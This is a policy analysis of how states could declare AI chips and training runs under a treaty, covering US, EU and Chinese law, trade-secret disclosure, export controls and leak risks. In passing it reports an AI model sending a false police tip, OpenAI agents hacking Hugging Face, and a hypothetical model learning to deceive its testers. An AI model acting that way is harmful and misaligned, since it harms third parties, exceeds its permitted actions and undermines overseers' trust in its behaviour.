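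Even an honest company can report only what it has noticed. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. If a duty to report "immediately" applied from the time of detection, it would have shortened only the delay between late September and early October. CNA adds that OpenAI and other companies disclosed several incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. An inspector who could read the logs might have found such incidents sooner.

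A voluntary accord that Trump signed with six companies in September may lead to some outside checking. The signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor could examine training records without giving the government a copy. But to put the findings in a declaration, the government would still need the right to read them and a way to penalise a company that dismissed an auditor it disliked. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, might supply part of this. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that a new draft would expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors.

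### Duties that are already law

American states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which outsiders would otherwise seldom hear about. All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

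California lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information it removed and why. The confidential reports are exempt from the state's public records law. A treaty could copy the redaction rule almost unchanged for its public tier, because readers can at least see that something is missing.

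A declaration based on the statute would still contain little information. The statute imposes no general duty to report chips or the exact compute of a training run, and it defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The 20 visa applications would probably not have qualified. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. US state reporting duties may not last, however. *Executive Order Seeks to Challenge Restrictive State AI Laws* (Edwards, 2026) describes an order from Trump that sets up a federal task force to challenge such laws in court and has regulators consider a federal disclosure standard.

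The European Union requires much more detail. Under Article 53 of its AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Annex XI lists the contents, which include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the size and sources of its training data, and the number of operations and time used in training. An official with this file would not need the formula C = 6ND to estimate compute, parameters or data, because the file would list all three. Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and must report serious incidents involving these larger models.

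The Commission can also check what it receives. It can demand further information under Article 91 and evaluate a model under Article 92, with access to the source code if necessary. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of these models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it made its first binding requests that month. Article 78 obliges officials to protect trade secrets. Of the systems compared here, the European one comes closest to what a national authority would need to declare training runs under a treaty.

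But these duties depend on whether a model is on the European market. An American developer that sells its model in Europe must comply even if it trained the model in Indiana, while a model that a company only uses internally in the United States will usually fall outside the Act. The Act also doesn't produce a register of all the AI chips in Europe, so European officials may have a detailed file on an American model without knowing how many chips are in their own countries.

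China's rules also apply mainly to services offered to the public. Under its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Under Article 19, providers must explain the source, scale and types of their training data during an inspection, and inspectors must keep commercial secrets confidential. However, Article 2 exempts organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could therefore train a very large model for its own research without falling under these rules, although the Chinese government may well have other ways to request the information.

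### When a company trains in a rented data centre abroad

Suppose an American developer rents 100,000 chips in Malaysia from a company based in Singapore. Malaysia is the host state, Singapore is the owner's state and the United States is the user's state. Each state has a reasonable claim to declare the chips.

Suppose also that the three countries have a million AI chips between them. The table counts the same chips by where they are, by who owns them and by who uses them. All the numbers are invented.

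| State | By location | By owner | By user |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 800,000 | 800,000 | 900,000 |
| Malaysia | 150,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Singapore | 50,000 | 150,000 | 50,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The total is right if every state uses the same method, but it can be wrong if they choose different ones, even when every declaration is honest. If the United States declares chips by user, Malaysia by location and Singapore by owner, the total is 1.2 million, because all three count the rented chips. If the United States and Singapore declare by location and Malaysia by owner, the total is 900,000, because none of them counts the rented chips. A state that wanted to appear to have fewer chips could pick the method that gave it the lowest count, so the treaty would have to choose one method for everybody.

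Regulating by location is probably the best way to obtain data on chips, because the host state controls customs and the power grid and can send an inspector to the data centre. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These disclosures would give the Malaysian government much of what it needs to declare chips, but very little information about what the data centres' tenants are training.

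The developer's state should declare each training run and list every site that contributed to it. Assigning declarations by location does not work because a run can be split between countries. Suppose a treaty limits each model to 10²⁷ operations, and the developer performs 6 × 10²⁶ at home and 5 × 10²⁶ in Malaysia. Each host would see a run below the limit, although the whole run is 10% above it. Only someone with the developer's records could easily add the two parts together. Once the developer's state has declared the run, Malaysia could confirm that the Malaysian site exists and has enough chips to have done its share, without learning anything about the model.

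American export controls would give the American government some of this information through licence conditions. A November 2026 rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries. The rule excludes transactions in which the recipient or end user has its headquarters in the United States, but the exporter must report them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Singaporean owner in the example would probably not qualify as the recipient, so its supplier might need a licence even though the tenant is American. Either way, the government would have a record of the chips' arrival but not of the training run.

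The same rule yields more information about Chinese customers than about American ones. It requires a licence when a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA puts the threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre cannot supply this information, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it. An American customer would pass the ownership check, and the exporter's files might contain nothing further about its training run.

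These records may also have a weak legal basis. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported a bill to extend its authority, apparently because it thought its existing authority was insufficient. If a court found the same, the government could lose the part of the rule that covers rented computing, and any declaration based on it would be incomplete.

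The export rule does contain a useful test for deciding which state is the user's: where the user's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. If a treaty used only the location of the company that signed the rental contract, the American developer could rent through a subsidiary in Ireland, and Ireland would have to declare a run it knew nothing about. The parent-company test would assign most runs to a single state, although a joint venture between an American and an Emirati company would need a separate rule.

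If Malaysia had not signed the treaty, it would have no duty to declare the chips or admit inspectors, but the United States could still require its own developer to report the run and the number of chips it rented. The treaty partners would have to accept that number without an on-site check, unless the chips' manufacturer could help. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has announced it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. A location check could support the claim that the chips were in Malaysia, but the American government would still depend on the developer's records to know what the chips had computed.

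## May a government pass a company's secret to another state?

A government that has lawfully collected a developer's training records may still have no right to send them abroad. The company and its home government may both have to consent, and the official who sends the records needs legal authority to disclose them. In the Malaysian example, the American developer might not mind if Malaysia told its treaty partners how many chips the developer rents. But the number is also the Singaporean owner's secret, the American government might object, and Malaysian officials would still need a law that let them disclose it.

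Competition authorities have dealt with this problem for decades. When the United States and the European Union review the same merger, the companies often sign waivers that let the two authorities discuss their confidential files. The authorities need these waivers because a 1991 cooperation agreement left each side's secrecy laws in place. An agreement between the EU and Switzerland, in force since December 2014, lets the authorities exchange some confidential evidence without the companies' consent, but restricts what they may use it for. Merging companies sign waivers because they want quick approval. An AI developer would have much less reason to let a rival state see its declaration, so an AI treaty would probably need something closer to the Swiss agreement.

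### What American officials may disclose

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) makes it a crime for a federal official to disclose a company's confidential information "to any extent not authorized by law". The Act covers trade secrets, processes, operations and confidential statistics, so it could apply to chip numbers. An official who breaks it faces up to a year in prison and must be removed from the job. The text has no exception for disclosures to foreign governments.

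Whether disclosure is legal therefore depends largely on what counts as "authorized by law". In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the carmaker tried to stop the government from releasing reports about its employment of women and minorities. The Supreme Court held that an agency's regulation can authorise disclosure only if it rests on a power granted by Congress and the agency adopted it by the proper procedure. A president's promise to a treaty partner would probably not be enough. Even a ratified treaty might not be, because the Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some treaties have no force in domestic law until Congress implements them. The safest basis for disclosure is a statute that specifies the data and the recipients.

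*Chrysler* also held that a company can't sue under the Trade Secrets Act over a disclosure it opposes, but can ask a court to review the agency's decision to disclose. Review helps only if the company finds out before the data leaves the country, so a statute should require advance notice.

Congress already allows this for medicines. Section 708 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the Food and Drug Administration give certain trade secrets, such as those from factory inspections, to a foreign government. The agency must first certify that the government has the authority and "demonstrated ability" to protect them. The foreign government must also agree in writing to keep them secret unless the company permits their release or the United States declares a relevant public health emergency. An AI statute could copy much of this, but it would be hard to certify a rival government.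 The Chinese government may be very good at keeping secrets from outsiders, but an American developer would worry more that it might pass them to Chinese developers.

Other statutes leave the decision to the executive. The Defense Production Act, the basis of the reporting duty President Biden imposed, lets the president release a company's confidential information after finding that secrecy would harm the national defence. The export control statute lets the commerce secretary release licence applications if that is in the national interest. Either power might support a first exchange of data, but a company could not predict who would eventually read its file.

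Anyone, including a foreign competitor, can also request a US federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Courts used to require evidence that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court dropped this test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Commercial information is now confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is necessary.

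A developer's training records would probably qualify for Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, since few people outside the company see them. The exemption only permits an agency to withhold records, but the Trade Secrets Act usually forbids releasing those that qualify. The government would still be wise to promise secrecy in writing and to name, in the same document, the treaty partners that will receive the data. Otherwise, a newspaper that later sought the records could argue that the company had submitted its data for circulation.

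How a company labels its data can also affect whether the data stays secret. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November chip rule, a company whose comments on the rule contain secrets must file a confidential version whose name begins with "BC" and a public version whose name begins with "P". The bureau treats any file with neither prefix as public. An AI treaty would do better to treat unlabeled files as confidential, so that a clerk who forgot the label could at worst delay a file's publication.

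### When the government has to pay

The American government may have to compensate a company even if it discloses the company's secret lawfully. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) applied this to trade secrets. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data about its pesticides before it could sell them. It said the data had cost more than $23 million to produce. The agency could use some of the data to assess competitors' products and publish some of it, and Monsanto claimed that this took its property.

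The Supreme Court first asked whether the data was property. That depends on state law, and Missouri, where Monsanto was based, protected trade secrets. The Court added that owners can sell trade secrets or put them in a trust, as they can other property. But an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right.

Next, the Court asked whether the government had taken the property. It gave most weight to whether Monsanto had a reasonable expectation, when it invested in the data and handed it over, that the agency would keep it secret. The answer changed with the pesticide law:

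- Before October 1972, the law made no promise of secrecy. Monsanto was in a heavily regulated industry and should have known that the agency might disclose the data. The Trade Secrets Act did not help, because a law that punishes officials for unauthorised disclosure does not promise a company that nobody will ever authorise one. There was no taking.
- From October 1972 to September 1978, companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the law forbade the agency to disclose marked data or use it for a competitor without consent. This was an explicit guarantee, so breaking it would be a taking.
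- From October 1978, the law told companies which data the agency could publish and when it could use their data for competitors. Monsanto submitted data on those terms in exchange for the right to sell pesticides. There was no taking.

The Court held that Monsanto could not block the disclosure in advance on this ground, because it could claim compensation afterwards. An AI company might therefore receive money years after its secret had left the country. Compensation for the weights of a leading model could also be very large, which is one more reason for the government to keep weights out of its declarations. A treaty could not remove the duty to pay, since the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that no international agreement can override the Constitution.

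According to a footnote in *Monsanto*, a company has no claim for the taking of a trade secret if published data shows that its pesticide is harmful and sales fall. The company has lost those sales because of the product's defects, not because it lost an advantage over its competitors. By the same reasoning, a developer could probably not claim compensation if a declaration revealed that its model had failed a safety test or caused an incident, but it might if the declaration revealed how to build the model.

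### A declaration under the *Monsanto* rule

The outcome for an AI declaration would depend largely on what the government had told the company beforehand. The predictions below are inferences from *Monsanto*, which did not involve a foreign government.

| What the government said when it collected the data | Would sending the data to a treaty partner be a taking? |
|---|---|
| Nothing about secrecy | Probably not |
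| The data would stay within the American government | Probably, if the transfer destroyed the secret's value |
| Named treaty partners would receive the data, and the company would get a licence in return | Probably not |
| Named treaty partners would receive the data, and every large developer had to provide it | Unclear |

The last row describes the most likely form of a declaration law, and later cases favour the company. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned a programme that made raisin growers hand part of their crop to the government, the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit like permission to sell dangerous pesticides. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court rejected a Massachusetts law that could have led the state to publish cigarette ingredients, although the manufacturers knew about the law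 and were free to stop selling there. A developer could argue that training a model is an ordinary business like growing raisins, and that a warning about disclosure does not make the disclosure a fair exchange. The government would reply that the most advanced models are more like pesticides. It would have a stronger case if Congress had first required a licence to train them.

A company keeps its trade secret after a confidential transfer if the foreign officials must keep the data secret and do so. If one of them passes it to a local competitor, the company suffers a loss, but its claim against the American government would be hard to prove. It would have to persuade a court that the government caused the loss, and not only the foreign official who broke the rules. Suing the treaty partner would seldom work either, because foreign states are generally immune from lawsuits in American courts.

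The pesticide law gives companies extra protection against foreign competitors. It forbids the agency to knowingly give a company's data to anyone working for a producer that sells pesticides abroad, unless the company agrees. People who want to inspect the data must state that they are not collecting it for such a producer. An AI treaty could require the same statement from foreign officials, including those who advise a state-backed developer. Without this requirement, someone who sits on a competitor's board could also read an American company's declaration.

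### Europe's confidentiality arrangements

European law is more explicit about this authority. Article 78 of the AI Act covers trade secrets, and its fifth paragraph allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries". The exchange must be necessary and comply with the relevant international and trade agreements. The two sides must also already have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees an adequate level of protection.

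The paragraph does not require the consent of the company or its home government, so the Commission could in principle send an American developer's file to a Japanese regulator without asking the developer or the US government. But an intelligence agency, a defence ministry or an international treaty organisation is not obviously a "regulatory authority". A treaty that assigned declarations to one of these bodies would need its own legal basis in the EU.

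Article 78 also limits how much data the Commission can hold, and therefore how much it could share. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and they must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. A treaty partner might want to compare a developer's latest training run with one from three years earlier, but the Commission might already have had to delete the older file. The parties could solve this by writing a retention period into the treaty and into European law.

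World trade law offers companies little extra protection. Article 39.3 of TRIPS requires governments to protect companies' secret data from unfair commercial use and disclosure, but only when they demand the data before approving a medicine or farm chemical that contains a new chemical entity, and only if producing the data took considerable effort. It therefore doesn't cover data submitted about a language model. Even for medicines, a government may disclose the data if this is necessary to protect the public, or if it takes steps to prevent unfair commercial use. An AI treaty could borrow the phrase "unfair commercial use", but its own text would have to apply the phrase to AI.

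### Export controls as a bar

A company that is willing to share its data may still need its government's permission. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains that American export rules cover software, source code and the electronic transfer of non-public technical data. The rules define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. A model's architecture or training code could meet that definition, but the number of chips at a site probably would not. The parts of a declaration that matter most to a competitor are therefore also the most likely to need a licence.

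The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration issued in its last week, added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, it required a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world, and officials would normally refuse one for countries outside a short list of allies. It also covered weights that a foreign company had trained abroad in a data centre built around American chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, but the text remained in the regulations until the November 2026 chip rule repealed it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the repeal included the control on weights.

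The United States has had no general licence requirement for model weights since 19 November 2026, but the government can still impose one on a single company very quickly. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter that required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The letter was the legal basis for the takedown that began with Amazon's warning. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company responded by switching the models off for everyone.

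Anthropic objected to the procedure, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute (Gulf News, *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*). A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners", and Fable returned on 1 July, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that the department never explained the controls. The letters concerned people using a model over the internet. If the government can require a licence for that, it could very probably require one before a developer sent the weights to a foreign inspector.

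Export licensing is a smaller obstacle when the American government itself wants to send the declaration. Existing rules let exporters send items to the International Atomic Energy Agency for nuclear safeguards, and to chemical weapons inspectors for official verification, without an individual licence. An AI treaty could add a similar exception. China would need one too, because Article 36 of its Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese developer would be unlikely to risk finding out whether a treaty inspector counts as such a body. Export controls therefore mainly let a government stop its companies from sharing on their own.

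### The dispute over Britain's AI Security Institute

In the autumn of 2026, the American government intervened in this kind of voluntary sharing. Since 2023, leading developers had let Britain's AI Security Institute test new models before release. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 and gave it only to American organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. British officials told the *Financial Times* that they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, and that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

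On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Its sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The administration official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The official also said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. British officials played down the effect and said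 the two countries were working closely together, according to the Bloomberg story carried by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

It is not certain that the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says it did, but Anthropic had withheld the model more than three weeks before Politico's report, and Politico wrote only that the company appeared to have agreed. Anthropic's launch announcement does suggest government involvement, since it said the company was coordinating with Washington to give more domestic and international partners access. GPT-6 Astra is harder to fit into the official's account. If the policy covered every frontier model, either American agencies had finished with Astra before the British tests or the policy was looser than the official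 said.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request, and credited lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Reuters relayed the report without confirming it, and neither the administration nor the two companies had responded to its questions (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the institute had regained access after 17 days. That is the time between the two newspaper reports, but by the day of the Telegraph's report the institute had gone 40 days without Mythos 5.1.

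At least one company was sharing again soon afterwards. At the start of December, the institute published results for GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, which both broke into the simulated network of a fictional research company, according to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026). TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was released two weeks before the results, and that OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version. The institute said it also planned to test other companies' models. The results do not show whether Anthropic ever handed over Mythos 5.1.

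The dispute is good evidence that a company's promise to a foreign government depends on its home government's tolerance. The White House apparently needed no published order to stop Britain's access, and Anthropic had learned from the June letters how quickly a request could become a prohibition. Britain had no legal power to insist on access. If the Telegraph is right, it regained access because a minister persuaded the administration to change its mind. The next administration could reverse that decision. A treaty that relied on voluntary tests would need the home government to commit to not obstructing them.

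The United States briefly held back models from Britain, but this doesn't show that it would refuse to exchange declarations with China. Britain had offered no comparable models in return, and the official's stated concern was the order of testing, not the loss of trade secrets. In a treaty with a rival, the American government would have already decided to share because it wanted the rival's data, so the company would more likely be the reluctant party. The dispute also involved access to a working model, which lets a tester see what the model can do but doesn't require the developer to hand over its training records. A rival state would probably receive more documentation than Britain but less access to working models.

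### Originator control

After a state shares data, its main protection is originator control, which requires the recipient to get the sender's consent before passing the data on. If the United States tells Britain the dates of a training run and Japan asks Britain for them, Britain must first get consent from the United States. The rule should also cover documents that Britain derives from the data, such as an analyst's summary, because they could contain the same secret. It should cover totals as well, since these can expose a single company's information.

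Between states, the originator is normally the government that sent the data, not the company that owns the secret. The United States could therefore let Britain pass on Anthropic's training dates without asking Anthropic. A developer that wanted a veto would have to get it from its own national authority, through a statute or a contract, and the authority would have to track every foreign request.

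The recipient state's law can help enforce the rule. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it an offence for officials to disclose information that another state supplied in confidence if the disclosure is damaging. The country's freedom of information law also exempts such information, but officials must still consider whether the public interest favours releasing it.

However, courts in the receiving state can override the sender. In 2010, the English Court of Appeal ordered the British government to publish seven paragraphs summarising American intelligence on the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. The foreign secretary had argued that this would break originator control and endanger cooperation with the United States. The judges took the risk seriously but did not accept that the rule bound them, and they gave great weight to the fact that an American court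 had already made similar findings public. The EU's highest court reached a similar result in *Sweden v Commission* (2007), after Germany objected to the release of its documents about the extension of an Airbus factory into a protected wetland. EU rules let a member state ask the Commission not to release the state's documents without its agreement, but the court held that the state must base its objection on one of the exceptions in the EU's public-access rules.

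Originator control also does not restrict how the recipient uses the data at home. A trade ministry that learned when an American model was due for release could time a subsidy for a local competitor without showing the declaration to anyone. For an AI treaty, this may be a bigger danger than onward transfer, and the parties would need a separate rule that officials may use the data only to check compliance. Such a rule would be hard to enforce because the sender would seldom know why the subsidy came when it did.

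If the sender discovers a breach, it can protest or stop sending data, as the United States did after Russia suspended New START. But a state that withholds its declarations may itself break the treaty, and it will probably stop receiving the other side's. Few governments would give up information about a rival's largest training runs because that rival had leaked a company's release date.

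## By what routes could declared secrets leak?

The treaty itself would give a recipient government the data, which it could then pass to its own developers. Secrets could also leak through an intruder in an authority's computers, an inspector who takes a job with a competitor, or a court or legislature that forces officials to disclose a file. The table compares these routes and includes rough judgements of the chance that each leak would be discovered.

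| Route | Who gains | Chance of discovery | Most useful safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient government tells its own companies | Developers the government favours | Low, because the result looks like ordinary competition | Less detail in the declaration |
| An intruder enters an authority's systems | The intruder's government, or anyone who buys the files | Moderate, but perhaps months late | Leaving the most valuable files with the company |
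| An inspector or evaluator joins a competitor | The new employer, possibly in the same country | Moderate for copied files, very low for remembered facts | Limits on what each person sees, and a wait before the next job |
| A court, legislature or records request forces disclosure | Every competitor | Nearly certain | A statutory exemption, and notice that lets the company object |

### Governments and intruders

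Suppose a ministry learns from a declaration that an American developer spent a third of a training run on reinforcement learning, and an official mentions this over lunch to someone at a local company. If that company released a better model six months later, the improvement would look like the company's own good engineering. The sender could make leaked documents easier to trace by giving each partner a copy with the same facts but slightly different wording. This would not help trace a spoken tip, so sending less detail is safer.

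A state that suspected a partner of misusing its data would also struggle to prove it. The law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes how, in July 2026, the US Justice Department gave up its prosecution of Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned enterprise, and three subsidiaries. The judge dismissed the charges with prejudice, so prosecutors cannot bring them again. The government had pursued the case for 15 years without getting a verdict, though the dismissal does not show that the companies were innocent.

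Intruders have already breached government offices that held sensitive data. In January 2025, the United States sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a hacker based in Shanghai, over a breach of the Treasury's network, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025). The intruder reached thousands of files on hundreds of computers, including files of the treasury secretary, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Sanctions Chinese Entities for Telecoms, Treasury Hacks*. The Treasury says Yin is affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, but the Treasury was itself the victim, and the government can impose sanctions without a trial. Intruders have also targeted treaty data. Dutch authorities disrupted a Russian operation against the chemical weapons inspectorate in 2018, and a breach at a tax authority exposed records that other governments had sent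 it.

Others besides the intruder's government may gain from a theft. In *Treasury Sanctions China-based Hacker*, the Treasury Department accuses another man in Shanghai, Zhou Shuai, of working with Yin to acquire data from sensitive American networks and sell it. If the accusation is right, stolen training records could go to any developer willing to pay. A national authority can keep its files on computers with no outside connection and watch for unusual copying, but it can protect the most valuable files better by never collecting them.

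### Disclosure by order

Companies usually find out about a forced disclosure, although sometimes too late to stop it. One risk is that prosecuting a leak could spread the secret further, because prosecutors have to show a jury what it was and why it had value. American law (18 U.S.C. § 1835) therefore requires judges to protect trade secrets during these trials and lets the owner explain under seal why the information should stay confidential.

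Legislatures are harder to control. The Freedom of Information Act gives American agencies no authority to withhold records from Congress. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. The Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that the Constitution protected him from prosecution for what he did there. A treaty could let a few legislators read declarations in a secure room. But if one of them read a developer's compute figures aloud at a hearing, probably only Congress could punish that legislator.

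### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that evaluators' staff would take proprietary information to rivals.

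One of these people described two safeguards under discussion. Company employees would watch the evaluators work, and nobody embedded at one laboratory could work at another at the same time.

Both safeguards have gaps. An observer can stop an evaluator from copying a file, but not from remembering its contents. Observers also see which files the evaluators open, so they could learn what the evaluators suspect, and a dishonest company could use this to hide evidence. The ban on simultaneous work would not stop an evaluator from going to a competitor the following month. It would also need a clear scope. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, which belongs to the consultancy Accenture, and the ban could cover one employee, all of Faculty, or Accenture's work for every other AI company.

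A waiting period between jobs would protect release dates and test scores, which lose most of their commercial value within a year, but it would do less for training methods. It may also be hard to enforce against private evaluators, because Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in California, which voids most contracts that stop people from working for a competitor. A treaty could impose a waiting period on official inspectors, but they often have immunity from prosecution in the country they visit. The treaty would have to say who could lift the immunity of an inspector who sold a secret.

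The companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not describe all of its discussions accurately. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve the full text of reports. It would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The companies' positions may have changed during the talks. The two sources said that both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. One person familiar with the matter said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

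OpenAI's answer leaves room for disagreement, because someone has to decide what counts as confidential. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information about risk can overlap with what a laboratory considers crucial intellectual property. For example, an evaluator might find that a model learned to deceive its testers because of how the developer scored its answers during training. Other experts need to know the scoring method to judge whether the developer has fixed the problem. But a competitor could also use the method, and the developer could honestly call it a trade secret. If the developer redacts it, readers of the report learn only that the model deceived its testers and that the company believes it has solved the problem.

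An investigation of an attack in July 2026 shows how much investigators depend on a company's cooperation. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examined what happened. They had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the non-profits edited its emphasis and tone after hearing the company's feedback. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been left out, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their choices.

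Companies choose their own evaluators, so METR and Redwood had reason to worry about being invited back. Inspectors with a treaty right of entry would have less reason to please the company, but the company would also find it harder to keep out someone it did not trust. The treaty might therefore let a state reject individual inspectors but not refuse inspection altogether.

### The theft at Google

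A company's own employees can take secrets too. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages from Google's network to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files described the design of Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of them work together as a supercomputer, and a custom network card.

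Around June 2022, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company in China, Zhisuan, and he told investors he could copy Google's technology and adapt it to build an AI supercomputer. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, nearly two years after the first upload. The delay may be partly because he hid what he was doing. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said an intern used his identification card to make him appear to be at the office while he was promoting Zhisuan in China.

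On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven of Ding's economic espionage convictions for insufficient evidence, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. Prosecutors had to prove that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria wrote that nothing at the trial had suggested that the people Ding worked with in China had government ties, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The Justice Department had pointed to Ding's application for a government talent programme in Shanghai, but he applied in late 2023, after the uploads at issue.

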